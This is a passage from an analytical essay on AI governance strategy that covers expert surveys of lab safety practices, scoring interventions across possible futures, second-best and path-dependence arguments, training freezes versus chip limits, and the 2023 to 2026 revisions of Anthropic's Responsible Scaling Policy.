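A later, more public survey found far more agreement than Muehlhauser had. In June 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues working with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reported what 51 experts thought of 50 practices that leading AI laboratories might adopt. The team had invited 92 people from laboratories, universities and civil society. All but one of the practices had majority support, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice. Almost everyone (98%) wanted risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and attempts by outsiders to break the safeguards.

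Muehlhauser's colleagues had disagreed about whether slower progress was good. That is compatible with the survey's results, because someone can want a laboratory to assess its risks without having a view about who should lead in AI or how fast it should arrive. The wording also made agreement easier, because respondents who agreed that laboratories should pause training if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" could each imagine a different threshold. Respondents were also asked whether laboratories should do each thing, but not what laboratories should give up to do it.

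Support was weaker for practices that required laboratories to share something with rivals or hold back a product. The three with the lowest average agreement were notifying other laboratories before deployment, not deploying models much more capable than any existing ones, and letting researchers from rival laboratories scrutinise a model. Of the fifty practices, the one on jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, but only 16.2% disagreed with it. Schuett and colleagues found the highest average agreement among people who worked at laboratories, which suggests that opposition from staff was not the main obstacle.

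People with opposed forecasts reached a similar agreement in November 2025. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors joined Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They all wanted alignment research, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, governments with more technical expertise, and no AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also thought that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

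None of these shared recommendations limits how capable AI may become. Eight months later, Kokotajlo's group published a plan in which two governments impose such a limit. For him, then, the recommendations he shares with Narayanan and Kapoor are worth having but far from sufficient.

### How the scores can mislead

A measure that does well under every vision on a list may still do badly under one that nobody listed. Leicht writes in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that AI policy long aimed at centralised, controlled and well-aligned frontier systems, and only recently began to move towards more decentralised proposals. A list drawn up by people who shared the old aim could contain many visions and still leave out a world in which ordinary people and small companies hold much of the power from AI. Even the funder's three targets mostly depend on what a few governments do.

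Suppose the funder adds this decentralised world and decides that strict security rules would shut out small developers, so cybersecurity scores −2 there, while verification scores 0. Cybersecurity's lowest score falls from 1 to −2, and verification now wins under the worst-case rule. The expected scores change much less. If the new world has a probability of 10% and the other three have 30% each, cybersecurity falls from 1.67 to 1.3 and verification from 2 to 1.8. The worst-case rule doesn't weight worlds by probability, so its answer depends heavily on which worlds the list's author includes.

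Lists also go out of date. A member of the Rethink Priorities team later commented that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that opened new opportunities for policy, so people might notice some odd omissions. A longer list only partly helps. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* distinguishes fifteen perspectives, but fifteen views from one community may still share an assumption. Counting the visions that favour a measure is also unreliable, because anyone can make the measure look more robust by splitting one favourable vision into three. Even if a measure does well under eight of nine visions, that is weak evidence for it if the ninth is the most likely.

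Coarse scores can hide differences that matter when choosing between interventions. CFG rated six of its twenty policies very urgent and the other fourteen urgent, so its urgency scores can't help anyone choose among the fourteen. If the funder's matrix recorded only whether each intervention helps, harms or does nothing, cybersecurity would score 1 in every world, verification 0, 1 and 1, and the wider lead 1, −1 and −1. Cybersecurity would then have the highest expected score for every w between 0 and 1. The case for verification at low values of w would disappear, because it depends on verification being four times as useful as cybersecurity in a halt. A funder who reads that cybersecurity is good under almost all visions therefore also needs to know how good it is under each.

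Points also have to mean the same thing in every column. If a funder thinks a successful halt would save many more lives than a successful balance of power, the halt column should have larger numbers. Otherwise, the sum will count the two successes equally.

Looking for robustness also favours harmless but weak measures. CFG kept policies useful in several scenarios and left out some that are highly specific to one scenario or face severe political barriers. Suppose an intervention scored 0, 0 and 10 in the funder's three worlds. A rule requiring benefits in more than one world would reject it, even though its expected score would be 3.3, twice that of cybersecurity, if the worlds were equally likely.

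Broader strategies also favor cheap measures. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. They recommend reporting rules, whistleblower protections, better evaluations and definitions that agencies can update. These measures would help in many futures and burden companies very little. By their estimate, an American reporting rule that the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would let governments spend almost without limit on such preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the money.

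This is a good argument for spending public money on expertise. But the strategy excludes almost anything that would noticeably slow innovation, even if it were necessary. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier development is undesirable and unrealistic, but that its supporters should still back the strategy's measures. They probably should, as long as these easier measures don't use up the time and political attention that a treaty would need.

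Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also looked for strategies that avoid the choice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names two things that humanity needs before it can enjoy the benefits of AI: a way for humans and AI to coexist that leaves humans with meaningful agency, and a security system stable enough to let people build that coexistence. Supporters of all three of the funder's targets could accept both, but they would disagree about the security system, since one group thinks it should rest on American dominance and another on inspectors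 in everyone's data centres.

Finally, separate funders can undo each other's work even if each has scored everything correctly. Suppose two funders, Alice and Bob, both accept the matrix, but Alice puts w at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2. Alice expects 2.1 from widening the lead and 1.9 from cybersecurity, so she pays for widening the lead. Bob expects 2.4 from verification and 1.6 from cybersecurity, so he pays for verification. In a balance of power, the −2 from Alice's grant cancels the 2 from Bob's.

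Alice and Bob could keep their different targets and both do better, by their own estimates, if they agreed to fund cybersecurity, which is neither's first choice. Alice estimates that their two current grants are worth 2.1 + 0.6 = 2.7 together, and that two cybersecurity grants would be worth 3.8. Bob's estimates are −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8 for the current grants and 3.2 for two cybersecurity grants. The cybersecurity figures assume that the second grant does as much good as the first. Each funder also has a reason to break the agreement. Alice, for example, would do slightly better by her own estimate if she broke it and Bob kept it. Cheating is easier to notice when funders publish their grants.

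### Spreading the money or concentrating it

A funder who can divide the money might look for a mix. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, 80% on cybersecurity and 20% on verification scores 1.6 in the US-led world, 2 in a balance of power and 1.6 in a halt. Its lowest score, 1.6, is higher than the lowest score of either intervention alone. But under this assumption a mix can't have a higher expected score than the best single intervention, because its score is a weighted average of the interventions' scores. If the three worlds are equally likely, this mix has an expected score of 1.73, compared with 2 for verification alone.

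Diminishing returns can make it better to split the grant. Suppose each benefit rises with the square root of spending, so that half the money buys 71% of the benefit. An even split between cybersecurity and verification then yields 0.71 × (1.67 + 2), or about 2.6. That is more than either yields with the whole grant, so even someone who cares only about expected value should split the money. But splitting can be worse if a project needs a minimum amount to work at all. Half the cost of a verification system might buy a prototype that no government will trust. If so, and if benefits from cybersecurity are proportional to spending, an even split yields only 0.83.

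Short timelines can also be a reason to concentrate. *Foundational beliefs* puts the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 at 50%, and says there is a substantial chance that within four years people will make the decisions that settle humanity's future. On this view, people urgently need to choose a strategy and carry it out. They are also in a better position to choose than they were ten years ago, because a transition this close will happen in a world much like the present one. Funders can therefore rule out some of the worlds they once had to allow for.

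Urgency makes delay more harmful, but it doesn't change which target is right. A funder whose w is 0.6 has no more reason to back the wider lead when time is short than when it isn't. A funder who thinks 0.8 and 0.5 are equally plausible values of w should use the average, 0.65. Cybersecurity is the best choice at that value, although the wider lead would be best at 0.8.

Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a version of this argument among former White House officials who had worked on AI under Presidents Biden and Trump. One thought the evidence that AI would keep progressing was strong enough to justify proactive measures such as export controls. Another wanted policy to stay flexible across several technical futures. They agreed about the stakes but disagreed about how much risk to accept and whether America gains more by controlling AI or by spreading it.

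Michael Dickens argues for breadth in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. He calls a plan depth-first if it is a chain of steps that each depend on their own condition, so that the whole plan fails if any one condition is false. He lists eight conditions for the success of Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he thought was the best from any leading AI company. For example, AI has to improve without unexpectedly large jumps, evaluators have to be able to detect dangerous capabilities, and a future Google has to devote enough computing power to alignment when other uses would be more profitable.

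A breadth-first plan instead has several actions that can each succeed where the others fail. If the first action depends on condition A, the second should work even if A is false, and a third should work if both of the first two fail. Suppose three conditions each have an independent 70% chance of being true. A plan that needs all three succeeds with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, while a plan that needs only one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

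Independence matters as much here as it does for chains. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI improves so fast that all three actions fail, and that otherwise each works with probability 87.5%. Each action still has a 70% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works falls from 97% to about 80%. Dickens is right to want the most breadth at the root of a plan, where the branches differ most. Three safety techniques that all need two more years of research add less protection than one such technique combined with a way to gain time.

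He calls Barnett and Scher's comparison of four scenarios the broadest plan anyone has published, and reads it as showing that the off switch and halt scenario depends on the fewest conditions. He also accepts that the number of conditions is only a rough guide, since what matters is the probability that they all hold. For example, a halt that needs two conditions, each with a 10% chance, would be less likely to succeed than a plan that needs eight conditions, each with a 90% chance (1% against 43%, if the conditions are independent).

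A commenter on Dickens's essay suggested paying people to write stories about well-behaved AI, in the hope that models trained on them would behave better. The commenter thought this unlikely to have a significant effect, but it would be cheap, harm nobody and could run alongside any other strategy. Such measures might add up to a meaningful reduction in risk, but only if there were very many of them. If the risk of catastrophe is 40% and each measure removes 1% of the remaining risk, ten measures reduce it only to about 36%.

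Supporting several strategies at once is easiest to defend for the field as a whole. A small donor who spreads $50,000 across five strategies may achieve nothing in any of them. If five donors each choose a different strategy, the field gets the same variety and each donor learns one subject well. Companies and governments have more reason than donors to prepare several plans themselves, because they can't count on somebody else to have a second plan ready. Dickens wants AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and he wants governments to require plans for each of a list of scenarios, such as slow and fast improvement in AI.

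A funder can also start with one intervention and prepare to switch to another. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* illustrates this with a board game. A team tests two simple strategies in a few billion simulated games. One is hopeless, and the other does reasonably well except in the endgame and certain other situations. The team starts the next game with the better strategy, notes the situations in which it performs badly, and plans how to respond if one comes up. Nobody can run billions of realistic simulations of the transition to superintelligence, so the funder has to identify the intervention's weak points by argument.

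In the matrix, a funder with w at 0.6 would start with cybersecurity and write down in advance what would change their mind. Serious talks between Washington and Beijing might lower w to 0.4, which would favour verification. A collapse of trust and a large, secure American lead might together raise it above 0.75. But if verification technology takes one to two years to prepare, a funder who waits for talks to begin may not have it ready in time. That is a reason to put some money into verification while cybersecurity still scores higher.

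## Checking the route: partial progress, path dependence and lock-in

A matrix gives each intervention one score per target, no matter how many steps lie between the intervention and the target. A funder who scores verification technology this way hasn't asked what the world would be like if treaty talks stopped halfway. Political philosophers have had a similar argument about whether people who want a more just society need a picture of a perfectly just one.

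The economist Amartya Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, argues that people can see that one society is more just than another without knowing what perfect justice requires. For example, they can see that the United States, where more than 40 million people then lacked medical insurance, was less just than an otherwise identical country where everyone had it. In the same way, knowing that Everest is the world's highest mountain doesn't help in deciding whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

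Sen also denies that people can rank societies by their distance from the ideal, because societies fall short in different ways. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, defends a limited version of this kind of ranking. If more of every intrinsically good thing is always better, he suggests, the best achievable state is also the achievable state closest to the ideal. But suppose the ideal has 10 units each of health and liberty, and people can reach either 9 of health and 3 of liberty, or 6 of each. Both options fall short by 8 units in total. To decide which is closer, people have to judge how much liberty is worth compared with health, and they could use that judgement to compare the two options directly.

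In 2010 the political philosopher A. John Simmons replied to Sen that reformers also need to know where a step leads. Someone at the top of Kilimanjaro is higher than someone at the foot of Everest, but has to come all the way down before climbing Everest. Simmons thought that reformers could choose between two lesser peaks by height alone only if both lay on equally good routes to the highest one.

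Sen and Simmons can both be right, since Sen compares states and Simmons compares routes. Sen accepts that a series of improvements need not end in the best possible society. He is mainly thinking of cases where people can't rank every pair of options. But even when they can, the improvements may not lead to the best option, because it may not be next to any of the good ones.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) calls the resulting dilemma "The Choice". In his example, a society can leave each of four areas of economic life to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets decide the rest, and the society scores 50 for justice. In the ideal, which scores 100, people vote on everything except the supply of private goods. Putting public goods to a vote would make the society look more like the ideal, but the score might fall to 40 because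 the rich could sway the vote. Letting a bureaucracy decide incomes might raise the score to 60, but would lead away from the ideal by giving unelected experts control over much of the economy.

The Choice arises more often when institutions strongly affect one another. Suppose a society makes ten yes-or-no decisions about its institutions, so that there are 1,024 possible societies, and can change only one decision at a time. If each decision has a separate effect, steady improvement always leads to the best society. At the other extreme, every decision changes the effects of all the others, so the scores of neighbouring societies, which differ by one decision, are unrelated, and each society has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten of its neighbours. On average, about 93 societies would then be peaks, where changing any one decision makes things worse, and only one of them would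 be the best.

Gaus borrows this model from Stuart Kauffman's work on genes. Real institutions lie between the extremes, but Gaus points to fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing one rule could produce very different outcomes depending on the other rules.

Simmons treats this as a reason to keep the ideal in view, but Gaus uses it to argue against steering by the ideal. If institutions interact so strongly, people can't predict how a very different society would work, so they can't be sure their ideal is worth 100. Gaus expects them to re-evaluate it drastically as they get closer. His objection is strongest against detailed targets. "A limit that both the United States and China can verify" requires much less prediction than a constitution for 2100, though a funder who adopts it should still expect to revise it.

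### Meeting some of the conditions

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting more of the other conditions may make things worse. This result, called the theorem of the second best, explains how a partial reform can do harm.

*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) works through a case with three equally important goods. The first has no tax, the second has a 10% tax that nobody can change, and the third has a tax that the government controls. If the third good's tax is anywhere up to 9.6%, abolishing it lowers welfare, even though doing so brings the economy closer to the model's ideal, which has no such taxes.

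This happens because people respond to relative prices. When the second and third goods have similar taxes, both are too expensive relative to the first, but their prices are right relative to each other. Abolishing the tax on one of them corrects its price relative to the first good but distorts its price relative to the other taxed good. The best tax on the third good is 4.6%. If the fixed tax is 100%, the best tax on the third good rises to about 26%, and abolishing any tax on it of up to 61% does harm.

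*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies the mathematics to the choice of moral and political principles. It can also describe plans for AI. Suppose a safe world needs both an enforceable limit on AI and open publication of research methods. The present world has neither and is worth 5. Publication alone would lower that to 3 because it helps reckless developers, a limit alone would raise it to 7, and both together would raise it to 10. Someone who counts the conditions met would say publication alone gets halfway to a safe world, but it makes the world worse if the limit never follows.

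Publishing first takes the world from 5 to 3 to 10, while setting the limit first takes it from 5 to 7 to 10. Both routes end at 10, but the second never makes things worse along the way, so people lose nothing if they have to stop early. It's therefore worth looking for a better order before accepting a period of harm as necessary for progress.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that reformers who don't know which way the second best lies should follow the ideal rule in each market. Lipsey replies that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving policy unchanged, because Ng assumes that losses grow faster as policy moves further from its best setting. Suppose the loss is the square of the distance and policy is 3 units away in an unknown direction. A one-unit step the right way cuts the loss by 5, from 9 to 4, while a step the wrong way raises it by 7, from 9 to 16. If both directions are equally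 likely, leaving policy unchanged is better on average.

However, Lipsey doesn't recommend always keeping the status quo. He points out that losses can't keep accelerating forever, or a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole society's welfare to nothing. He concludes that no general rule works and that reformers need specific knowledge of the case. An AI funder has a further reason to doubt that the status quo is safe, because AI keeps advancing whether or not the funder acts.

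### How likely finishing has to be

Sometimes every available order of steps makes things worse for a while. Suppose two countries could reach a joint limit on AI by passing through states worth 5, 4, 3, 7 and 10, starting at 5. At 4, companies have let inspectors in and lost some trade secrets. At 3, both countries are also holding back their AI, but neither trusts the inspections yet. At 7, the inspections have proved reliable, and at 10, the limit is secure.

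Let q be the chance of finishing, and suppose that the only alternative to finishing is being stuck at 3. Starting is better than staying at 5 if

10q + 3(1 − q) > 5,

which means that q must be above 2/7, or about 29%. If the world could instead move to a dead end worth 6, such as a modest domestic safety law that uses up all the political support for a treaty, the threshold rises to 3/7, or about 43%.

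Both simple tests fail here. The directional test, applied one step at a time, rules out ever starting, because the first step leads from 5 to 4. Someone who looks only at the probability of reaching 10 will start even if the chance of finishing is 1%, although the expected result is only 3.07. The calculation should include the chance of finishing, the value of the end state, and the value of each point where the route might fail.

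Failure may also leave the world somewhere better than the worst point on the route. Suppose each of the four steps has the same chance of success, and a failure leaves the world at the point it has reached. Starting is then better than staying at 5 if each step has about a 52% chance of success, even though the chance of completing all four is only 7.5%. For starting to be better than the dead end worth 6, each step needs about a 71% chance, which gives a 26% chance of completing all four.

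The thresholds also depend on whether people can turn back. If the two countries could return from 3 to 5 at any time, any chance of finishing would justify an attempt, ignoring the time spent below 5. A "dead end" may also have a way out. If a world at 6 kept a 25% chance of reaching 10 later, it would be worth 7 on average, and the harder route would need a 57% chance of success to match it.

Revolutionary socialists who fought reform overestimated q, with terrible results. The Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray* recounts that they opposed the reforms that led to European social democracy because they knew the reforms would make things better, and feared that workers would then settle for a less bad but still unjust system. In the terms of the example, they refused a dead end worth 6 to keep 10 within reach. The essay holds that their socialist paradise was never possible,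 which makes q zero, and that tens of millions of people died where this way of thinking prevailed. Being stuck was therefore also far worse than they had assumed. Simmons's view does not justify such a route, because he thinks that steps towards an ideal must themselves be morally permissible.

### Why early steps can count for more

The value of a step may depend on when people take it. The economic historian Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including chance events, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

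The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of this. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

The expected final share of red is always equal to its present share. If r of the n balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

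(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n,

and the same holds for every later draw. Slipping one extra red ball into the urn at the start therefore moves the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, the same extra ball moves it only to 51/101, or 50.5%. The chance that red ends up with a majority rises from 50% to 75% in the first case and to 54% in the second.

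In a more extreme case, one competing technology can drive out the other. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. By chance, one side gets ahead, and soon everybody has to use it. Paying a few drivers to switch would then achieve nothing. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one.

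Arthur then builds a model in which two technologies, A and B, improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of the adopters naturally prefer A by 10 units and the other half prefer B by 10 units. They arrive in random order, and each adoption makes that technology one unit better for everyone who comes later. At first, the lead shifts back and forth. Once A is 11 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so no one adopts B again. On average, it takes only 121 adoptions for one of the technologies to get that far ahead. A technology that is five ahead has a 73% chance of winning.

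Reversing the outcome gets more expensive with time. When A is 11 ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than one unit is enough to win the next natural supporter of B, but when A is 100 ahead, it takes more than 90 units. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, presumably because people don't want to adopt a technology they expect others to abandon.

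Researchers disagree about how often this produces bad outcomes. David's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, but *Paul David on Path Dependence* (Klein, 2007) notes that critics have seriously contested the facts of that case, and of alternating versus direct current and VHS versus Beta video. To show that people are trapped in an inferior standard, one has to show that a better one exists and would be worth the cost of switching. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David responds that the critics have mostly misunderstood what the idea implies for policy. For a funder, it is enough that the outcome depends on what came first, which is much easier to establish than that the outcome was a mistake.

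Railway gauges are an example of path dependence. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. The article lists David's three conditions for path dependence: parts that have to fit together, growing benefits from using a common method, and investments that are hard to undo.

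Verification technology could meet all three conditions. Monitoring equipment has to work with chips, data centres and inspectors' procedures, each new country gains by using the system that others already trust, and replacing the equipment later would be expensive. The first design that works tolerably well may become the standard, even if it reveals too many commercial secrets or is easy to fool. The funder could therefore have more influence now than in five years, but its mistakes could also do more damage. This is a reason to pay for trials of two competing designs before governments commit to one.

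In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser expected a "crunch time" for the most important decisions about AI. He guessed that if one came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. But he warned that many of the most influential decisions might come earlier and would be hard to recognise at the time. Both could be true for the same reason as in the urn, where an early ball has a large effect on the outcome but looks like any other ball when someone adds it.

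### Why AI might make choices last

The influence of early choices has usually weakened eventually. Dictators die, empires collapse, and new technologies make old standards irrelevant. If some upheaval has a 2% chance each year of wiping out a choice's effect, the effect has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the annual chance is 0.01%, the effect has a 99% chance of lasting that long.

MacAskill argued in August 2025 that AI could bring about a change of this kind, which he calls persistent path dependence. He gives two groups of reasons: people would have more control over the future, and there would be less disruption. For example, a ruler could write a constitution into AI systems that never age and can copy themselves exactly, and better surveillance could stop a revolt before it started. If technology eventually reached its limits, no new inventions would cause disruption.

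A regime might not need to start with a permanent method of staying in power. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the possibility that it could last long enough to find better methods, which would then keep it in power long enough to find better ones still. A regime with a constant 10% chance of falling each year has about one chance in 38,000 of surviving for a century. If it can halve that risk every five years, it has about a 36% chance of never falling.

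This argument depends on AI removing more sources of disruption than it creates. That is plausible for a settled world with mature technology, but much less so for the next few years, when new systems could repeatedly upset companies, armies and governments. If so, choices made just before things settle may matter more than choices made now. The possibility of lock-in still affects the earlier calculation, because a risky route was acceptable on the assumption that people could turn back from a bad state. If AI makes turning back harder, people should demand a higher chance of completing the route before they start.

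### Frozen training and growing stocks of chips

In the debate about pausing AI, much depends on the route. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for three years while the stock of available chips keeps doubling every year. The first run after the freeze can be 2³ = 8 times larger than the last one before it. If governments also freeze the stock of chips, there is no such jump.

| Largest possible training run | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
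|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Freeze on training only, ending after 3 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Freeze on training and on the chip stock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In his February 2026 interview, MacAskill gave this growing stock as a reason to oppose an immediate ban on new training runs. That objection needs care, because the largest run in the table after three years is the same size with or without a training freeze. The freeze removes the intermediate runs, of sizes 2 and 4. Researchers would have studied those systems, and the public and governments would have had time to react to them. But the freeze also gives the world three years to work on safety and build institutions before anyone trains a larger system.

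How good a bargain this is depends on where people learn most. If researchers can make steady progress with today's systems, three extra years are worth a lot. If they learn mainly from systems close to the dangerous ones, as both Bostrom and MacAskill expect, they may learn little during the freeze and then have to learn very quickly. If the sixfold slowdown that the AI Futures Project expects from a tenth of the computing power also works in reverse, eight times as much power makes the final acceleration towards superintelligence

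6^(log₁₀ 8) ≈ 5

times faster. A stage that would take a year with today's chips would then take about ten weeks. But the same would be true three years from now if nobody had frozen anything.

Supporters of a pause have two good replies. First, governments can raise the limit in stages when the freeze ends, so that developers train systems of sizes 2 and 4 before anyone trains one of size 8. Second, a freeze may reduce the demand for chips. If it cut the growth of the chip stock from 100% a year to 25%, the jump after three years would be about twofold. The second reply is weaker because companies also need chips to serve their customers, and a freeze on training wouldn't stop that demand from growing.

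A staged restart works only if the agreement is still in force when the freeze ends. If the agreement collapses, everyone can use the whole stock at once, as Davidson feared would happen under Plan A.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a freeze, 20% after a freeze with an orderly restart, and 45% after a freeze that collapses into a race. If c is the chance of collapse, the freeze reduces the risk as long as

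(1 − c) × 20 + c × 45 < 30,

which means that c must be below 40%. If governments also limit chips, and the risk after a collapse is therefore only 35%, the freeze helps as long as c is below 67%.

Chip companies and their governments would have more reason to resist a limit on chips, though, so the agreement might be less stable. If the chance of collapse is 35% for a freeze on training alone and 60% for the wider freeze, the overall risks are 28.75% and 29%. The wider freeze is safer if it survives, but its overall risk would then be slightly higher because fewer such agreements would survive. However, the wider freeze may be easier to check. Inspectors can watch the few factories that make advanced chips, whereas a data centre that serves customers can look much like one that is training a model.

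Limiting chips also leaves some of the problem in place. If better algorithms doubled what each chip could do every year, there would still be an eightfold jump after three years with no new chips, compared with a 64-fold jump if the number of chips doubled every year too. One of AI 2040's critics proposed destroying the chip factories, which would slow any new race further but would be very hard to undo if the danger turned out to be smaller than people thought.

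If Barnett and Scher's off switch were already in place, governments would begin a halt with better tools for managing its end. But the off switch alone can't ensure that two governments agree on when to end the halt.

No government has tried a freeze like this, so both sides rely on models and guesses. The argument about stockpiled chips is strong against a freeze that covers only training and has no plan for ending, but much weaker against one that limits chips or has a credible plan to restart in stages. Opponents of a better-designed freeze have to rely more on other objections, such as the chance that less careful developers would catch up.

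### When the next step is not enough to go on

A funder can't work out a whole route for every small grant. Three features of a route suggest when the extra work is worthwhile.

Effort may bring almost no benefit until it passes a threshold. Suppose two governments will sign a treaty only if inspectors would have at least an 80% chance of catching a secret project. One grant raises the chance from 30% to 50%, a second raises it to 70%, and a third raises it to 85%. The first two achieve little by themselves, so a funder who judges each grant separately may refuse both and never reach the third. The funder should therefore find out who will pay for the third grant before making the first. Crossing a threshold can also do harm, as when a campaign that has gone well for years makes one demand too many and loses public support.

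Irreversible steps need an even earlier check. For example, a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Other steps are reversible in principle but become harder to undo every year, like the choice of technology in Arthur's model. It helps to estimate how hard the decision would be to reverse in five years, and who would have both the power and the motive to reverse it.

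Competitors' reactions can change the route while someone is following it. Arthur kept his model simple by assuming that nobody promotes either technology or sets its price, but AI companies and governments constantly do such things. Suppose a leading developer with a two-year lead stops for a year. If its rivals continue at the same speed, the lead falls to one year. If they see an opportunity and speed up by half, it falls to six months. If they feel less pressure and slow to half speed, it falls only to 18 months. The developer can't predict which will happen from its own pause alone, so it has to ask what its rivals want and what they will be able to see.

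Security audits at a few AI developers need much less of this checking. Each audit helps on its own, and the developers can drop the scheme next year if it fails. Thieves may turn to whichever developer the grant left out, so the funder should at least identify that developer.

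## How a stepwise strategy fared: voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, AI companies made safety promises in policies that they wrote themselves and could rewrite at any time. These promises were much larger than a scheme of security audits, which a developer could drop after one bad year, but they were no more binding. Many people who feared a catastrophe supported the policies as a move in the right direction and put off the question of what rules should eventually follow.

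Anthropic published the first of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and theft, and it would pause development and deployment if that protection wasn't ready in time. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would require.

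When it revised the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described its original hopes for it. The first, and the only one within its control, was that staff would work on safeguards sooner because they would treat them as a condition for launching a model. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that the copies might grow into industry standards or laws. It hoped that a model that crossed a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The highest levels would probably need protections that no company could provide alone, and Anthropic hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

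By 2024, the promises had become part of a wider plan in one influential circle of AI safety researchers. They thought nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies might accept conditions that would lead to a pause once the danger was plain. The pause would buy time to build AI systems that could double or triple the pace of research, and to control them with methods that didn't have to work on more capable ones. These systems would then help people solve the harder technical and political problems. The researchers put the least effort into this last stage, and many hoped to improvise. Each stage depended on the one before it, whereas the moves in Karnofsky's playbook could succeed separately.

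### The fear that small steps would replace large ones

Supporters of an immediate pause objected that the promises would take the place of real limits. A minister who hears that companies already have safety policies has a reason not to regulate them. A promise to pause later, if tests show danger, makes a demand to pause now look unreasonable. Designing tests also takes up time that researchers could spend campaigning for a law.

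Supporters of the promises could reply that a conditional commitment is much easier to agree on. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept it, since they expect it to impose almost no burden until then. Tests would also give legislators something definite to write into law.

Both sides could be right about how the promises work and still disagree about the result. Suppose that without the promises, legislators have a 50% chance of seriously attempting a binding limit, and an attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding, so the overall chance of a limit is 20%. Suppose the promises lead to better tests and better-informed officials, which raises an attempt's chance of success to 60%. If the promises also make people feel that the problem is being handled, and the chance of an attempt falls to 30%, the overall chance of a limit drops to 18%. If the chance of an attempt falls only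 to 40%, the overall chance rises to 24%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### What became of the promises

This section traces Anthropic's policy because it came first and many companies modelled theirs on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's website, compares the February 2026 version with its predecessors.

| Earlier commitment | Position from February 2026 |
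|---|---|
| Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| A pause if safeguards lag behind | Dropped |
| Security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing a model | Now a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards set out two levels ahead | Now only one level ahead |
| A case that risks are acceptable, once AI can do a junior researcher's job | Now a recommendation, with a higher threshold |

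Anthropic also added a commitment to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself. It would try to match any rival's safeguards that were more effective and similar in cost.

The promise to pause had been weaker than many people thought. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version, in 2024, broadened this considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) expanded the footnote into an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors". No single change looks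 like an abandonment, but together they made a nearly unconditional promise depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic had two main reasons for the 2026 revision. One was that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. The other was that the thresholds hadn't worked as expected. Anthropic's models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

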